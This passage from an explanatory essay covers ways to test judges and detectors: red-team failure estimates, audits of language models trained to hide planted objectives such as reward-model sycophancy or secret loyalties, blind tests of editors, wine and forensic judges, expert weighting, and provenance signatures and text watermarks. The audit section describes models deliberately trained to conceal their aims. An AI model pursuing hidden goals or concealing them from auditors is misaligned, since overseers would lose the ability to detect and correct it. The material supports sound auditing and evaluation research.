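Together the teams know of 30 different failures (20 + 15 − 5), so about 30 of the estimated 60 remain to be found. The estimate is rough. The total would be 75 if the teams had four failures in common, and 50 if they had six. It also depends on how someone decides whether two harmful answers are examples of the same failure.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a use of the method in software security. One team looks for flaws in a program and leaves them unfixed, to see whether a second team finds them again. The result is less useful if developers change the program quickly, and AI developers replace their models often.

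The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find, but real teams often share blind spots. If neither team speaks Thai, for example, both will miss failures that occur only in Thai. The model could have 60 such failures on top of the estimated 60 without changing the teams' results.

Failures that are merely harder to find also make the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 20 obvious failures and 100 obscure ones, and each of two teams has a 70% chance of finding any given obvious failure and a 5% chance of finding any given obscure one. On average, each team will find 19 failures, about ten of which the other team will also find. The formula then gives an estimate of about 36 failures in all, of which the teams have found 28 between them. They would think they had found more than three-quarters of the failures, but they would actually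 have found less than a quarter of the 120.

Conversely, the estimate will be too high if the teams divide the work so that one tests medical questions and the other tests coding, because they will find few of the same failures.

### Searching for a flaw that someone planted

Researchers can check whether a search works by planting a flaw in a model and asking people to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this made its answers worse, and to conceal that aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

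This suggests that access matters, but the teams may also have differed in skill. Even if access made no difference, and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The experiment proves that people can find a hidden aim in some circumstances, but not how often they would find other aims, because it tested only one.

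For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to get around this limit. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent, rather than a human team, investigated each model. When the agent could only chat with the models, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts. With the best additional tool, it succeeded in 58%.

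The agent's success varied widely with the behavior. Using chat alone, it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17. A researcher who had planted only one of these behaviors would have measured a hit rate of 94% or 27%, depending on which they chose. Models that had learned a behavior from documents describing it were also easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations.

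The agent's task was also easier than a real audit. The agent was told there was a planted behavior to find, and it could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, and a developer might spend weeks investigating each false alarm.

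## How to test expert judges and when to rely on other evidence

An organisation can test its judges by planting items whose answers it already knows, as researchers do when they test audits of AI models. For example, a magazine can test how well its fiction editor recognises AI-written stories by planting stories whose origin it knows among the submissions.

### Running the test

1. Decide exactly what the editor has to judge. "Is this AI?" has no clear answer for a story that a person drafted and a model polished. "Did a model write most of the sentences?" does.
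2. Gather stories of known origin. The magazine can generate the AI-written ones with current models and take the human ones from before 2022, or from authors who kept their drafts.
3. Remove names, cover letters and formatting that would reveal the source, and shuffle the stories.
4. Repeat some stories without telling the editor.
5. Have the editor give each story a probability of being AI-written, alone and before learning any answers.
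6. Work out the hit rate, false alarm rate, reliability and calibration.

The human stories should be chosen carefully, because if they all date from before 2022, the editor may notice that only the AI-written ones mention recent events.

Hiding the source matters even when judges mean to be fair. Pucilowski (2019), in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years*, describes running the California State Fair's wine competition. At first he told judges which region the wines came from, and kept judges from that region off the panel to prevent favouritism. One panel, knowing its Cabernets came from the Napa Valley, gave none of the 30 or 40 wines a gold medal because none seemed good enough for Napa. He later withheld region and price. He also had a computer shuffle the wines, though judges still tended to assume the first glass couldn't be the best.

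Suppose the editor reads 200 stories, half of them AI-written, plus 40 blind repeats. The table groups the 200 stories by the probability the editor gave.

| Editor's probability that AI wrote the story | Stories | Share that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 20% |
| 30% | 50 | 36% |
| 70% | 40 | 65% |
| 95% | 50 | 88% |

If the magazine counts any probability above 50% as a flag, the editor flagged 70 of the 100 AI-written stories (a 70% hit rate) and 20 of the 100 human ones (a 20% false alarm rate). The editor's probabilities are useful because the share of AI-written stories rises with them, but they are too extreme at both ends. Their Brier score is 0.37, compared with 0.50 for someone who says 50% every time. If the editor also changed the verdict on 8 of the 40 repeats, some of the mistakes come from inconsistency, which a second reading might reduce.

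### How many items a test needs

A percentage from a test has a margin of error of roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of items. An editor who is right about 75% of 50 stories has a margin of 12 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%. At the bottom of that range the editor is wrong about more than one story in three, and at the top about one in eight. Halving the margin to 6 points takes 200 stories.

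The hit rate needs its own sample because it depends only on the AI-written stories. With 25 of those, a hit rate of 75% has a margin of error of 17 points. By the rule of three, a judge would need to assess about 300 human stories without a false alarm to show that the false alarm rate is below 1%.

The stories also have to be independent, as a red team's prompts do. Fifty stories generated by one model from a single prompt may provide little more evidence than one story.

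### Making the test resemble the work

A test of 100-word extracts is a poor guide to how well an editor will judge whole stories, which offer more clues. If the magazine creates its test stories by asking a model for "a short story" and using whatever comes back, they will also be easier to identify as AI-written than a submission from someone who had the model imitate a published author.

The base rate is the hardest thing to match. When the editor in the example was 95% sure that AI had written a story, the editor was right 88% of the time, but AI had written half of the test stories. If AI wrote only 5% of real submissions and the editor judged them the same way, those judgments would be right only 28% of the time. The magazine can calculate this from the hit rate and false alarm rate, but it can't calculate how much less vigilant the editor will become when AI stories are rare.

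Planting AI-written stories among real submissions would measure how well an editor detects them in ordinary work. If the editor reads 1,000 submissions a year and AI wrote 50 of them, planting another 50 would raise the AI share from 5% to nearly 10%, making the work less realistic. Planting ten would barely change the share, but a 70% detection rate on ten stories has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. A reasonable compromise is to measure skill with a large separate test, then plant a few stories a month to check that the editor does about as well in ordinary work.

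Test items also go out of date. One of the readers who were good at spotting GPT-4o's articles missed most of those by o1-pro, so the magazine should add stories from new models as they appear. Keeping some old ones is useful too, as long as the editor doesn't remember them. If the editor's score falls only on the new stories, the drop is due to changes in the models rather than a decline in the editor's skill.

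### Tests for wine judges

The State Fair once required its judges to pass a qualification exam that tested their consistency. After giving such tests for eight to ten years, Pucilowski told judges "you are NOT that consistent", and he included himself. The fair has since dropped the exam.

Hodgson and Cao (2013), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, developed a stricter test from the premise that an expert gives similar scores to identical wines. The tester decides how close scores must be to count as similar, then calculates how likely a judge is to pass by luck. A judge who picks awards at random has a 6% chance of giving three glasses of the same wine the same award. If neighbouring awards also count as similar, the chance rises to 34%, and the judge would have to pass the test with four different wines to lower it to about 1%.

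When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to results from a major wine competition, few judges passed, and many who failed had vast experience in the wine industry. Hodgson and Cao began to doubt that experts can be consistent under competition conditions. When most experienced people fail an accreditation test, the job it tests for may be impossible.

A judge can also pass by scoring timidly. Pucilowski warned that someone who gives only bronzes and silvers will never be far from the other judges' scores, and considered this the mark of a poor judge. Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, therefore measured judges' bias, their ability to discriminate between wines and the variation in their scores. These separate measures are more useful for training than a single pass mark. A competition can adjust for a judge who scores every wine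 two points too high, but not for one who can't tell the wines apart.

### Blind tests in crime laboratories

Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their analysts, but the analysts usually know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that such tests differ from routine cases in their packaging and paperwork, and that scholars have criticised them for being too easy. Analysts may also behave differently when they know someone is checking.

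The Houston Forensic Science Center disguises its tests of analysts as ordinary cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the quality division submitted 973 test samples between 2015 and 2018, in fields from toxicology to fingerprints. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that the programme will eventually yield an error rate for each discipline as the laboratory practises it, the kind of figure American courts have asked for but rarely received.

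The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory, but this doesn't mean the analysts always found the right answer. In the firearms tests, examiners decided whether the same gun had fired two bullets or cartridge cases. None of their results up to June 2021 was unsatisfactory, but they answered "inconclusive" on about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. If the other 60% were all correct, their accuracy would be either 100% or 60%, depending on whether inconclusive answers count as wrong. A tester has to decide this before the test starts. Asking for a probability avoids the problem, because an examiner who can't tell says 50% and is scored on that.

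### Examining the item before its context

Even a skilled examiner who has just studied a suspect's clear fingerprint may wrongly see its features in a smudge from the crime scene. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) proposes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to prevent this. The examiner studies the evidence from the scene alone and records what it shows and how confident each judgment is before seeing the suspect's sample.

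An earlier version, published in 2008, let examiners revise their first analysis as much as they liked if they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues think documentation makes bias visible without preventing it, so they would limit the changes. An examiner could revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by a second examiner, or be forbidden. They cite an FBI study in which a mistaken identification involved substantial revisions after the examiner saw the comparison print. They argue for the procedure in their letter but don't report a trial of it.

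A magazine editor could easily do something similar by reading a story and recording the probability that AI wrote it, then looking at a detector's score, and only then reading the email accusing the author. A hospital could have doctors enter a diagnosis before the AI's recommendation appears, as clinicians did in the study of ear images.

The procedure doesn't help if the comparison sample is itself a forgery, as one was in the Hitler Diaries affair.

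### Giving better experts more weight

After testing several experts, an organisation can give more weight to the judgments of those who did better. In the best-known method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, experts answer numerical questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. For example, they might estimate how many of 100 AI-drafted discharge notes contained a wrong dose. For each question, they give a low, middle and high number, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

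The three numbers divide the scale into four intervals. Over ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 of the true answers to land in them. Cooke measures how far the expert's results depart from this:

deviation = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

Here N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fall in an interval and p is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate at least this much by chance. This probability comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

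Calibration alone would reward very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Informativeness is Σ p ln(p / r), where r is the share of the whole scale that an interval covers. In this example, expert A's ranges typically run from 25 to 75 on a scale of 0 to 100, and expert B's from 40 to 60.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
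| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 72% | 28% |

B is more precise but too sure, so A gets most of the weight. Suppose the hospital then asks how likely it is that more than 30 of the next 100 notes will contain an error. If A answers 30% and B answers 80%, their weighted average is 44% and their plain average is 55%.

Ten questions are barely enough. If two more of the true answers had fallen outside B's ranges, one above and one below, B's weight would have dropped from 28% to about 1%. Many users of the method would then exclude B.

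In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned whether the method's advantage over equal weights would hold up on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke tested this in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) by setting the weights with 80% of each study's questions and scoring them on the rest. The performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative, but calibration was somewhat worse. Cooke was evaluating his own method, but 26 out of 33 would be very unlikely if it had no advantage.

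The test questions also have to resemble the question the experts will be asked to judge. A toxicologist who gets a high weight for answering questions about drug doses hasn't shown that they can judge whether a model wrote a note.

### More judges, or software as well

Adding judges improves accuracy when each is right more often than not and they make different mistakes. If each judge is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time with three judges and 90% with five.

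A majority vote catches fewer problems when most judges miss them. The urologists recognised 40% of the abstracts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A majority of five independent judges at that level would recognise only 32%. They would also raise fewer false alarms, but could still barely tell the two kinds of abstract apart. In that case, the money is better spent on finding one person with the right experience, or on software.

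Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people paired with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better one, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. Losses were typical of tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

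When a person reviews a program's answers to yes-or-no questions, the person improves on the program only if more than half of the overrulings are correct. Suppose a program is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, and a person overrules it 100 times and is right in 40 of them. The person corrects 40 of the program's 50 mistakes but adds 60 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 70.

People can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), doctors who had access to GPT-4 while working through written cases scored 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than that second group. GPT-4 is old, and doctors may use AI better now, but a better model also makes it harder for a doctor to add anything.

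Dividing the work can avoid these problems. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Based on that sorting, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read the riskiest. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. They did 44% fewer readings and had nearly the same rate of false alarms.

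Similarly, an editor could let a detector screen every submission and then investigate the few it flags by asking for drafts or asking whether a translator used AI. This gives the editor information the detector doesn't have. Rereading the prose and overruling the detector by instinct would probably make the result worse.

### Signed files

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for attaching a signed provenance record to a file. The camera or program that makes the file computes a short digital fingerprint of it, adds statements about how it was made, and signs the package with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the fingerprint, which won't match the signed one if someone has changed the file since.

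A valid signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for this exact file, but not that the statements are true. A person could use a camera that signs its pictures to photograph a fake X-ray on a screen, and the signature would be genuine.

The record is also easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that taking a screenshot, saving a file again or converting its format can remove it. A missing record is therefore weak evidence about the origin of a picture from the internet. It would be much stronger evidence in a hospital where every real X-ray had one. The study that RSNA publicised, in which radiologists had trouble spotting fakes, recommended automatically attaching the technologist's signature when an X-ray is taken. Signing genuine items is more secure than marking fakes, because a forger has good reason to remove a mark but can't easily produce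 a hospital's signature.

### Watermarks in text

A file's signature is lost when someone pastes the text elsewhere, so developers watermark the choice of words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally chooses between them using a random number. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding words instead. SynthID compares candidate words in tournament rounds, using the key to determine the winners. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether winning words appear more often than they would in unwatermarked text.

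A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose the key gives every possible next word a 0 or a 1, so that ordinary text averages 0.5 and watermarked text averages 0.6.

| Words checked | Chance that unmarked text averages 0.6 or more |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.2% |
| 400 | 0.003% |

The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in computer code or a list of facts. Light editing probably won't remove it, but a complete rewrite will. Each developer has its own key, so a check for Claude's watermark can't detect text from another company's model. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the watermark out, because they control how the model picks words.

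A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release written by a person could carry the mark if Claude was used to clean it up or translate it. Anthropic says the mark is much more likely to be detected in a translation, where Claude chooses every word, than after proofreading, where Claude may make too few corrections. A prize that bans AI-written stories could therefore wrongly disqualify an author who wrote a story in Spanish and had Claude translate it.

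Unlike a reader or a detector such as Pangram, a watermark check doesn't depend on stock phrases or tidy endings, so a human author whose style resembles AI prose is no more likely than anyone else to fail it. When readers already suspect a story, a watermark check is therefore much more independent evidence than a second opinion on the style. Finding no watermark wouldn't clear the author, because another model might have written the story. Anthropic's detector is also limited to a private preview for groups such as regulators, news media and educational organisations.

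### What the EU now requires

The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic marks output worldwide, including output from many older models, but on some of these the text mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control word choice.

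The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply. Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged it adequate in July. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, explains that providers following the code should add signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and offer a free way to check for them. For now, someone with a suspicious text has to try each company's detector in turn, but signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

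Short texts remain a gap. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussing it with major providers. Many product reviews and exam answers are shorter than that.

The Act also requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text about matters of public interest, to label them. Text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so an unlabelled news article may still contain AI writing.

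### Raw data and formal proof

Provenance records can establish where a result came from, but not whether it is right. To check a scientific result, an editor can ask for the raw data, such as the instrument's original files or the full, uncropped image of a western blot. A specialist can then repeat the analysis instead of judging whether the finished image looks real, since peer reviewers couldn't tell AI-altered laboratory images from real ones.

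Simply asking for raw data can reveal problems. In *No raw data, no science* (2020), Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor of the journal *Molecular Brain*, reports asking for raw data from 41 submissions before sending them to reviewers. Authors withdrew 21 of the papers, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. He suspects that in some cases the data had never existed, although authors may also have kept poor records or preferred a less demanding journal. Raw data can also be fabricated, and AI makes this easier, but doing it convincingly still takes more work than altering one picture because the files have to agree with one another and with the published result.

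Formal proof is stronger but applies to far fewer questions. Once Lean accepts a proof, people only have to check that its definitions, assumptions and theorem statement are the intended ones, as in the quantum computing project. Proofs about software need the same check. For example, a proof that a hospital's program never exceeds the maximum dose in its table does not protect patients if the table is out of date.

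### What testing costs

Testing the fiction editor takes 240 readings. At ten minutes each, that is 40 hours, or a full working week. Someone also has to collect the stories and confirm where they came from. A magazine that gets a few dozen submissions a month may find it easier to ask every finalist for drafts.

Test conditions can make good judges look worse than they are. An editor who would normally search for an author's earlier work or call the author cannot do either with an anonymous story. The test fairly measures how well the editor judges prose alone, but it is a poor test of the magazine's whole process. To test that process, the magazine would have to plant submissions with cover letters and invented authors, as Houston does with its cases.

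Judges may learn to spot planted tests. Suppose an editor recognises a fifth of the planted stories as tests and judges all of those correctly, but judges only 60% of the others correctly. The measured accuracy is 68%, which is higher than the editor's accuracy on real submissions. The magazine can check for this by asking the editor to flag any story that seems like a test. Telling judges in advance that there will be tests does less harm than one might expect, as long as they can't tell which items are tests. The expert tasters in the UC Davis study knew their judgment was being evaluated, but not which wines were the test.

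In a hospital, a planted error that a doctor misses, such as a wrong dose, could also reach a patient, so someone else has to know about every planted error and remove it in time.
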